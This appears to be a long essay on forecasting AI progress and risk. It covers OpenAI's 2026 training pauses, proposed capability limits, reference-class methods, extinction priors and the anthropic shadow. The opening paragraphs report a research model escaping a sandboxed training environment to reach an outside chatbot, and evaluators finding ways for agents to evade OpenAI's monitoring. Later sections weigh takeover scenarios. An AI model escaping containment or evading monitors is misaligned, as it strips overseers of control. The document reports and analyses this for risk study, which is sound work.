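The second pause began on September 20, after a research model escaped a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*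 reports that training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified these fixes.

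The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of one doubling. Permanent safeguards could cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If this applied to everything the company did, and its compute doubled yearly, the extra computing would set it back by about three months. The true delay is shorter, because not all of its work needs such monitoring.

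OpenAI also now requires models to pass safety reviews before employees can use them and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases and says the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet them.

A pause at one company does not stop the industry. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's first pause with Meta's push to go faster. A competitor that keeps working gains ground, which gives the paused company a reason to restart. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports suspicions that OpenAI's pause was marketing, or that other companies might use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or for another reason.

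*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a lasting slowdown in AI progress would reduce the risk of war, but that progress after a temporary pause could be more sudden and destabilizing than without one, especially if some countries kept working in secret. A pause would be more useful if governments spent the time agreeing on what to do next.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a coordinated slowdown. Under their plan, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

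Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it during training, before a model has learned to do anything useful, and models don't reach a maximum score on it as they do on ordinary tests.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's record supports him, since hardly any of its progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have counted toward a limit on perplexity.

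Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit on prediction could keep making its models more capable through later stages of training, which the limit would not cover. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning in both of its 2026 pauses.

Even with a better measure, the length of the delay from the limits would depend on whether companies could show that their safeguards worked. If they could do so quickly, each limit might delay them by weeks, as the pauses did. If nobody could, the limit would become an indefinite halt, provided that governments enforced it or every leading company complied. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot guarantee such a halt by themselves, because companies that reject the limits could continue their work.

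## Which past cases AI should be compared with

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could estimate the chance of a depression because there are past depressions to count. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so anyone who forecasts its effects from history has to compare it with something else. People have compared AI with electricity, failed prophecies and the arrival of human beings among the other apes. These comparisons give very different answers. Most concern how fast AI will spread or whether it will be good, and have little bearing on whether a shock could delay it.

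### How the method works

Kahneman and Tversky (2013), in *Intuitive prediction*, a later printing of a paper from the 1970s, observe that forecasts depend heavily on judgment even when a mathematical model produces the number. The two psychologists wanted forecasters to check their judgment against the record of similar cases. Budzier, in *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, gives the procedure in three steps:

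1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, such as how far each one went over budget.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Kahneman had learned the need for this himself. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making, and its members guessed the work would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert had known this record but still made an optimistic guess, because he was thinking about the team's plans rather than other teams' results.

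In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) describes an experiment with the same lesson. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before the holiday, while people who just named a date expected to finish four days before it. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

Most practical tests of forecasting from past cases come from construction. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) examines the method's first use in project management, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected a cost of £320 million, including an allowance for risk. Data from earlier rail projects suggested adding 57% to the basic estimate, without that allowance, to keep the chance of an overrun to 20%. This raised the figure to £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776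 million. It combined parts of two planned routes, so the forecast is hard to check, but the adjustment did bring the estimate closer to the final cost.

Flyvbjerg also describes the method's use on Crossrail, a £15 billion railway under London that opened more than three years late and about £4 billion over its 2010 budget. The method did better in 2016, when Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on 56 projects. Reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time, and they worked best when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

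Park writes in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003, but that it has not caught on in the United States. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note that the method has spread, though questions remain about its validity and limits. Kahneman and Tversky designed it to correct honest mistakes, but a planner who wants a project approved can choose a comparison class that makes it look good. Someone arguing about AI can likewise choose past cases that favor their conclusion.

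### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the underlying problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen fall ill if they live in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis get better there. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so his doctor can justify either sending him or keeping him at home.

The natural solution is to look only at Englishmen with tuberculosis, but each further detail leaves fewer cases to count, and nobody else matches the patient in every respect.

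The choice of past cases affects some forecasts more than others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the past data used, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with past cases. As an example, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

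Large amounts of data don't always settle the choice. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* discusses pairs of models that fit the evidence equally well on every test considered but make very different predictions. It recommends a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within each of many overlapping classes. Among Englishmen to whom a model gives a 70% chance of recovery, about 70% should recover, and the same should hold among people with tuberculosis. A hospital with thousands of patients can check this, but nobody can check it for AI because the most relevant classes have only a few members.

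### The comparisons people make

The main classes in the debate, and what AI would do if it behaved like their members, are:

| Class | Past cases | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Useful technologies | Thousands, from the plow to the vaccine | It eventually makes most people richer and healthier |
| Predictions of doom or paradise | Religious and secular prophecies | Neither one happens |
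| General technologies that spread slowly | Steam power, electricity, computers | It changes the economy over several decades |
| Shifts between growth eras | Two or three | Output soon doubles in weeks or days |
| More capable species | Humans, perhaps other apes | It takes most resources and may wipe humans out |

Miron's argument from failed warnings belongs in the second row. Yudkowsky recounts that a LessWrong user called taw widened the class to include every belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. That would count against Kurzweil's hopes as much as against fears about AI.

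The best-known defenders of the third comparison are Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people and institutions adopt even very powerful inventions slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for about 40 years after the first power stations opened, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around small motors. World output has not jumped so far, which fits this pattern. But AI already does part of AI research, while electric motors could not design better motors, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy may limit AI's abilities less than it limited electricity's.

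Hanson makes the growth-era comparison, which depends on the disputed data for ancient economies. People who worry about extinction often make the comparison with species. Nick Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans are more intelligent, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on AI in the same way.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

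In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used comparisons like these to estimate a prior, a probability to start from before considering arguments about AI itself. For each comparison class, he estimated how often its members caused an extinction or something he treated as comparable. Where he could, he converted this rate into a risk over the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

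His priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The 50-year figures for the main classes are:

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| More intelligent species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
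| AI accidents so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defective products | Near 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The last two columns show how much the estimate depends on the method of averaging. The largest numbers mostly determine an ordinary average, while very small numbers can greatly lower a geometric mean. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's ordinary average is about 4%, more than a hundred times his geometric mean of about 0.03%.

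He acknowledges that the exercise is rough. In the row for AI accidents, the geometric mean is higher than the highest entry, which is impossible for a true average. He found those data too sparse to be informative about extinction anyway. The 58.5% for products is the share of car models that manufacturers had to recall within 50 years, and a recall is far less severe than human extinction.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to intelligent species. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived, though climate change may explain some of those losses. He then considered whether superhuman AI resembles humans in particular or intelligent animals in general. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as he knows the other seven never caused an extinction, so averaging the 50% across all eight gives 6.25%. Averaging it across all 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

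Neither division is obviously right. The comparison with humans worries people because AI might surpass every existing species, as humans did and other primates did not. But people design AI and can try to control its goals, while mammoths could not influence human evolution. Speed is also a problem, since humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to the assumption that AI would do as much damage within 50 years, because it computes so fast, and the assumption that it would do almost none by then.

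His class of known threats includes asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. The highest estimate comes from biological terrorism. If attacks follow the same statistical pattern at every size, the chance that one kills eight billion people is about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over 50 years. He thinks known threats probably give too low an estimate for AI, because an AI with goals, unlike an asteroid, could pursue the last survivors.

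He also estimated what share of the resources now available to people would come under AI control. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above his figures for extinction. For example, humans use about half of the world's land, but most other species still exist. He also treats governments and companies, which control a large share of the economy, as a kind of superhuman intelligence. That comparison is weaker because they are made up of people and depend on those people's cooperation.

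He also estimates that about 18% of the inventions that might have seemed likely to transform the world did so, compared with about 1% of all the historic inventions on his list. An optimist who expects AI to transform the world because it is an important invention therefore needs a reason to think it is more important than most.

### Surviving dangerous inventions

The estimate from threatening inventions is the easiest to reproduce. Freitas-Groff assumed that each invention had the same unknown chance of causing human extinction, and described his uncertainty about that chance with a Beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of imaginary past extinctions and survivals, so Beta(0.5, 0.5) starts with half of each and gives an initial estimate of 50%.

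Each real invention that people survive adds one survival. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + n) = 0.5/(n + 1)

For seven inventions this gives 0.5/8, or 6.25%, and for 81 it gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how he counted. He reached 81 by listing individual inventions that someone might have feared, and about seven by estimating how many would have seemed plausible threats. Counting broad categories instead gave nine cases and an estimate of 5%. If only nuclear and biological weapons are comparable to AI, there are two cases and the estimate is 17%.

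The starting assumption matters just as much. No invention has caused human extinction, so the 0.5 on top of the fraction comes from the prior and not from history. The next table shows what happens when it changes:

| Prior | Before any inventions | After 7 | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

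Freitas-Groff considers his figures something like an upper bound because they leave out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

He also calculated how dangerous the inventions could have been without making survival very surprising. If each had carried a 48% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all seven. For 81 inventions, the corresponding risk is 5.5% each. A short record of survival therefore rules out only very high risks, even before accounting for the fact that only survivors can look back on it.

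### Harm during past transitions

AI could turn out badly without causing extinction. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, accepts the comparison with past technologies but argues that it supports pessimism about the coming decades. It claims that the shifts to agriculture and industry, which set the standard for transformative AI, harmed the great majority of the people who lived through them, although later generations gained enormously.

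Farming produced more food, but according to the essay it worsened health and shortened lives for about ten thousand years. Larger populations also fought larger wars. Skeletons support the claim about health. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the bones and DNA of 167 ancient Europeans and found that early farmers were almost four centimeters shorter than expected from their genes, a sign of poor food or frequent illness in childhood.

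The case against early industry is more mixed. Death rates rose in the crowded British cities of the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children. Wages also lagged behind output. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. But life expectancy in England as a whole stayed at about 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s. Britain's population also roughly doubled in the first half of the century, and such growth had usually pushed wages down in earlier times, so many workers might have been even poorer without industry.

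The essay also exaggerates factory employment, putting it at over a third of the British population in 1840. Textile workers were the largest group of factory workers, and in 1839 they numbered about 420,000, less than 2% of the United Kingdom's population. Many more people worked in manufacturing at home or in small workshops.

Some technologies helped people at once. The essay's examples include vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control, and perhaps refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. It suggests that inventions that meet a need directly tend to be good from the start, whereas those that change production or coordination tend to give powerful groups an advantage over everyone else. AI could be both kinds, since it could find new medicines and also replace workers.

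One reader objected that many of the harms were old, because deaths in cities had outnumbered births since Roman times and poor families had always needed their children to work. The same reader thought electricity and telecommunications had spread fairly smoothly and benefited people as soon as they were connected. Another pointed out that many hunter-gatherers suffered extremely high rates of violent death, so farming may not have made life more violent.

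The choice of cases is another weakness, as the essay acknowledges. Agriculture and industry inspired the argument, so they can't also be used to test it. The author took further examples from a list ChatGPT supplied, then asked it a leading question about whether each could have been harmful at first.

The author suggests that, if the pattern does hold, AI's harmful period could be shorter than agriculture's, which lasted about 10,000 years, and industry's, which lasted about 100. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend toward shorter periods. The author offers odds of two to one that, if superintelligence has led to a reasonably good future by 2040, most people will agree that AI did more harm than good for some part of the transition.

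None of this counts against the claim that progress will continue, because people can suffer greatly from a technology without being able to stop it. Farming spread even though farmers were less healthy than foragers, because it fed more people on the same land. British manufacturers kept building factories while the surrounding cities were dangerous to live in.

### The dispute over the outside view

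Yudkowsky objects to the way people use base rates to end an argument. It does make sense to rely on a base rate in some cases. If a student has handed in dozens of essays, each a day before the deadline, and says the next will be ten days early, it makes sense to ignore the student's reasons and predict one day. This is because the new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and roughly the same causes are at work every time.

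He thinks self-improving AI fails this test against every proposed class. It differs from the invention of farming far more than one student essay differs from the next. If he had to choose a class, he would pick one containing the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and conclude that people who expect the future to resemble the past will look absurdly cautious. He calls this exchange of favorite classes "reference class tennis". Which class was right becomes clear only after the event.

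Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and make only vague predictions from them. Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He objected that plausible mechanisms are too easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. In his view, growth rates had proved useful in economics, while "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had not.

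*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) gives an example that seems to favor reasoning about causes over extrapolating trends. The past trend gave no sign that processor speeds would stall in 2004, but engineers who understood the physical limits had reason to expect it. However, the chip industry's experts did not fully act on this knowledge. A researcher who later checked their official forecasts found that they had warned of the physical problems well in advance, yet until 2005 they still published speed targets that proved far too high.

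The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it used for extending a trend, trusting experts, averaging several models, correcting for bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He argued that experiments by Kahneman and others support the use of reference classes, and that people had come to trust these other practices because they went by the same name. He did not object to reference classes, but wanted people to name the method they were using.

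One commenter thought this went too far, because some loose comparisons are useful. In the 1990s, for example, several well-known researchers wrote that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect. Anyone who heard the same claim decades later had a reason to doubt it without studying insects or AI. The commenter would have been satisfied if people said "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Muehlhauser had suggested the same change eight years earlier, so that people would remember that other reference classes exist.

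Narayanan and Kapoor go further than either on extinction. They say that extinction from AI has no reference class, though they describe this as "a matter of degree, not kind". They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or industrial revolutions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate how often large asteroid impacts occur, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can apply physics. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI, since officials could not justify the numbers to the people those policies would burden.

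Their comparison of AI with electricity in one essay can be reconciled with their rejection of historical comparisons in another. They accept that past technologies can offer general insights, and how fast factories adopt a machine is a more familiar problem than human extinction. A harder problem for them is that governments have to decide how to respond to the risk even if nobody can calculate it, and a government that ignores it for that reason is acting as if it were small.

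Freitas-Groff defends reference classes as a starting point. People are bad at judging very small probabilities, and a rough base rate suggests whether to begin near 1% or near one in a million. He accepts that people can endlessly counter one class with another, but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a given answer. Someone with a high estimate of extinction risk, for example, usually has to rely on the comparison with humans' effect on other animals. This is a good argument for listing the classes but a weaker one for averaging them, because the average depends on weights he chose by judgment.

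### Choosing between classes

Muehlhauser writes that forecasting from a reference class of past cases works best when those cases have a similar causal structure to the new one. Past financial crises are a fair guide to whether investors would cut spending on data centers, because the same fears and debts would influence the decision. Neither those crises nor the history of electricity is a guide to whether a superhuman AI would follow instructions.

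Cases also have to be chosen without regard to how they turned out. An optimist who collects only failed prophecies of doom leaves out the warnings that came true. Epidemiologists predicted a severe pandemic for years before 2020, and engineers knew before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the levees of New Orleans could fail. A pessimist makes the same mistake by collecting only harmful revolutions, or by picking humans out of all the primates because humans caused extinctions.

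The number of past cases also matters, provided that they are independent. Barro and Ursúa found 152 falls in output, but many came from the two world wars and the Great Depression. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on 53 technologies. By contrast, there have been only two or three shifts between growth eras, and only one species has come to dominate the planet.

We can also test a reference class by imagining how a forecaster would have used it in the past. Expecting continuity and expecting a revolution can both turn out to be wrong. In 1939, a forecaster who compared the next new explosive with all earlier ones would have expected a modest improvement, but the first atomic bombs were thousands of times as powerful for their weight. In 1960, a forecaster who compared nuclear power with coal and oil might have expected it to take over the world's energy supply, but it never did.

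Using several reference classes protects an estimate against one bad choice, and Muehlhauser recommends weighting them by relevance, but this helps only if some of them are relevant. The discussion under *Multitudinous outside views* includes a warning against using a poor reference class merely because nobody can find a better one. Estimating extinction risk partly from car recalls is a clear example of this mistake.

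By these standards, the evidence about ordinary shocks is much better than the evidence about whether AI will be good. Economists have many recessions, financial crises and limited wars to count, and AI companies depend on the same lenders, power supplies and trade as other firms. But no large set of past cases includes anything like a machine that can outthink people. Confidence that such a machine would be safe, or that it would be fatal, therefore has to rest on an argument about how it would work.

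## Whether a record of survival can be trusted

Past cases can also mislead because they cover too few years, or because the worst outcomes would have left nobody to record them. Both problems weaken the optimists' claim that a trend that continued through the twentieth century will probably continue through the next shock. The first problem probably matters more, although philosophers have argued more about the second.

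### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To find out how high the risk could have been, suppose that nuclear wars come at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of getting through n years without one is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5%, the usual statistical standard, gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record:

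r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For 81 years without nuclear war, the upper limit is 3.7% a year, which would mean a 52% chance of nuclear war in the next 20 years. Lower rates fit the record better, so this limit should not be read as an estimate. But the record is little help in choosing between low rates. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% at a rate of 0.1% a year and 44% at 1% a year, so anyone who thought 1% more plausible to begin with has little reason to change their mind. Over the next 50 years, a rate of 0.1% gives a 5% chance of nuclear war, and a rate of 1% gives a 39% chance.

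The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. If it was much higher in 1962 than in 1995, the limit applies only to the average risk, and the next decade could be riskier than any so far.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence, including war between states, have declined. Historians call the decades since 1945 the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether this peace could be luck.

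The data cover 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, count as large.

| Years in which the wars began | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) kept the wars' real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, and repeated this many times. In these simulated histories, a new war is as likely to be large in 1990 as in 1914. Even so, 62% of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

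Long quiet periods are common in the simulations because wars vary so much in size. Clauset explains that if Americans' heights varied in the same way around their real average, 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. On the curve that best fits the larger wars, each time the death toll rises tenfold, wars at least that deadly become about 30% as common. The data therefore give no reason to think the Second World War was the worst possible. The model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as that war.

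The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years, while Pinker's claim is about one particular stretch. At the average rate, we would expect about 34 wars in 64 years, eight or nine of them large. The chance of five or fewer large wars is roughly 15%, which is suggestive but weak evidence of a change.

Clauset also calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. If there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since passed the threshold for a large war many times over. One or two large wars between 2003 and 2026 is about what the long-peace rate predicts.

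But there have been so few large wars that a real change may have happened without being detectable yet. Clauset concludes only that any change was not dramatic, and told Nautilus that a model that included who fought, where and why might give an answer sooner.

Pinker's case relies partly on dividing deaths by population. Clauset objects that this assumes wars should get deadlier as world population grows, so that doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much that almost any series divided by it will fall. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel defend deaths per 100,000 people as the right measure of the chance that a random person will die in a war. They found stronger evidence of a decline using that measure.

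Neither measure is ideal for forecasting AI, because AI development depends more on which countries fight than on how many people die. Clauset suggests that peace among European powers may have offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total unchanged. A lasting peace among the countries that make chips would protect AI development even if the world total never fell. But wars between such countries are so rare that a few decades without one are little evidence that they have stopped.

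### Disasters that would leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often the deadliest disasters occur. Anyone who studies the past descends from survivors, so nobody can find a disaster in their own history that killed everyone. The "shadow" is the set of histories that left no observers.

Their example, which also appears in Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some long period. Humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

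1. On 500 planets the volcano erupts, and people survive on 50 of them.
2. On the other 500 it doesn't erupt, and people survive on all of them.
3. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and on 50 of these, or 9%, they find an eruption in their past.

The true chance of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is:

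(1 − P + PQ)/Q

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that the past is no guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

Even if the argument is right, the effect is small for disasters that people usually survive. With a 90% chance of survival, the factor is only 1.06. The wars, depressions and pandemics that might delay AI nearly all leave plenty of people to record them, so a selection effect cannot have hidden many of them. The argument is more relevant to the claim that AI's results will be good, because optimists often support that claim by pointing out that humanity has survived every technology so far.

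### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors find too few eruptions on average but denies that they should adjust their estimates. Survival is itself more likely where eruptions are rare, and this exactly cancels the bias. To see how, suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50% or 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets of each kind:

| | Chance of eruption 50% | Chance of eruption 10% |
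|---|---|---|
| Eruption, everyone dies | 450 | 90 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| All planets with survivors | 550 | 910 |

Suppose you start with even odds that eruptions are rare, then find none in your planet's past. Survivors would find none on 500 dangerous planets and 900 safe ones, so you should now be 64% confident that eruptions are rare. You would make the same comparison if you had never heard of selection effects. It takes into account both the lack of past eruptions, which 91% of survivors would find on the dangerous planets and 99% on the safe ones, and your own survival, which happened on 550 dangerous planets and 910 safe ones. If you ignored your survival, you would be only 52% confident.

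Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have watched humanity die out, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can estimate the eruption rate from Earth's record in the ordinary way. A human with the same facts has no good reason to reach a different estimate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live, and must then play again with either gun. People who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of living through both rounds, and people who switch have about one in 1,000. If survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to keep it.

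Selection does bias some records. Thomas's example is a researcher who looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This finding is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already lived to 100. The same finding would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them when they were young. Farmer and Lafond's sample of improving technologies is biased in the same way as the sample of centenarians.

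One version of the shadow may withstand these objections. If the universe contains enough inhabited planets, some will have survivors however dangerous eruptions are, so the existence of survivors is no longer evidence about the danger. According to the forum essay, the argument then works, but only if you consider yourself a random pick from all observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. A commenter defended the shadow by arguing that we could never have observed our own extinction, but later withdrew the argument.

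The critics have the better case, but Thomas acknowledges that his analysis relies on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Correcting for the effect may not change much anyway. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that selection could not bias. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early. Earth, however, formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. By Thomas's account, this implies fewer than one disaster every 2.5 billion years, while the simple 3/n method gives one every 4.5 billion.

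If we reject the anthropic shadow, 81 years without nuclear war count for as much as 81 years without any other rare event. But the record is still short, so the upper limit on the risk is still 3.7% a year.

### Natural extinction risk

A much longer record gives a much tighter limit. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is very likely below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000.

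Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether selection could have produced a misleadingly long record. This could happen if a species needs a long time to develop language and science, because only those lucky enough to survive that long could study their past. In their simplest model, where science is equally likely to arise at any time, this changed the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few species that developed science would have to do so quickly and would look back on a short history, but ours is long. The bias is larger in models where science requires several steps or becomes more likely over time, but the limits fail only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe. Other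 species also provide a check, because humans could still be here to count them if they had died out, and mammals typically die out at rates well within the limits.

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. People could not have died out in a nuclear war in 50,000 BCE, so surviving that year is no evidence about nuclear weapons. For newer risks, the record starts when the danger does:

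| Record | Length | Highest yearly risk at the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|
| No human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 years | 1 in 67,000 |
| No nuclear war since 1945 | 81 years | 1 in 27 |
| No catastrophe caused by an AI chatbot since ChatGPT | 4 years | About 1 in 2 |

The last row is useless as a forecast. Even four years overstates the relevant experience, because the models of 2026 are so different from those of 2022.

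Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risks.

Natural disasters could delay AI without killing everyone, but most are too rare to matter much to a forecast for the next few decades. One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometers happen once every 17,000 years, which implies about a 0.1% chance of one in 20 years. Asteroids at least a kilometer wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years. Disease is the main exception, because modern travel can spread a natural outbreak much further than before.

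### Near misses

Salisbury complains in Palladium that optimists ignore what else could have happened, and this also applies to their charts. Child mortality fell from 43% to 4% over two centuries, and a chart of that decline would look the same whether or not the world came close to nuclear war in 1962. As an example of how much can depend on luck, Salisbury cites a bomb that exploded in a Munich beer hall in November 1939, 13 minutes after Hitler had left early because of fog.

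The nuclear record supports this complaint, but less firmly than popular accounts suggest. Some false alarms are well documented. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on American warning computers as a large Soviet attack, and officers had to check other sensors to rule it out. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Other people would have had to make further mistakes for either alarm to cause a war, so how close they came is a matter of opinion.

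The submarine incident of October 1962 is harder to assess because the story depends largely on what crew members remembered decades later, and accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. Salisbury writes that the captain wanted to fire at Florida, but the submarine's nuclear weapon was a torpedo designed for use against ships. Sinking American warships with it might well have led to all-out war, though Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were both looking for a way to avoid one.

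Optimists can answer that something prevented war in every near miss, so the more near misses a critic counts, the less dangerous they can have been on average. Suppose there have been ten, each equally dangerous. If each had carried more than a 26% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been below 5%. With 30 near misses, the same would be true if each had carried more than about a 10% chance.

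This answer limits the danger but doesn't remove it. Ten incidents, each with a 10% chance of causing war, would together carry a 65% chance of war, so getting through them all would take only moderate luck. A single crisis can matter just as much. If Kennedy's odds were right and such a crisis comes once in 81 years, crises of that kind alone add an average risk of 0.4% to 0.6% a year, or roughly 8% to 12% over 20 years.

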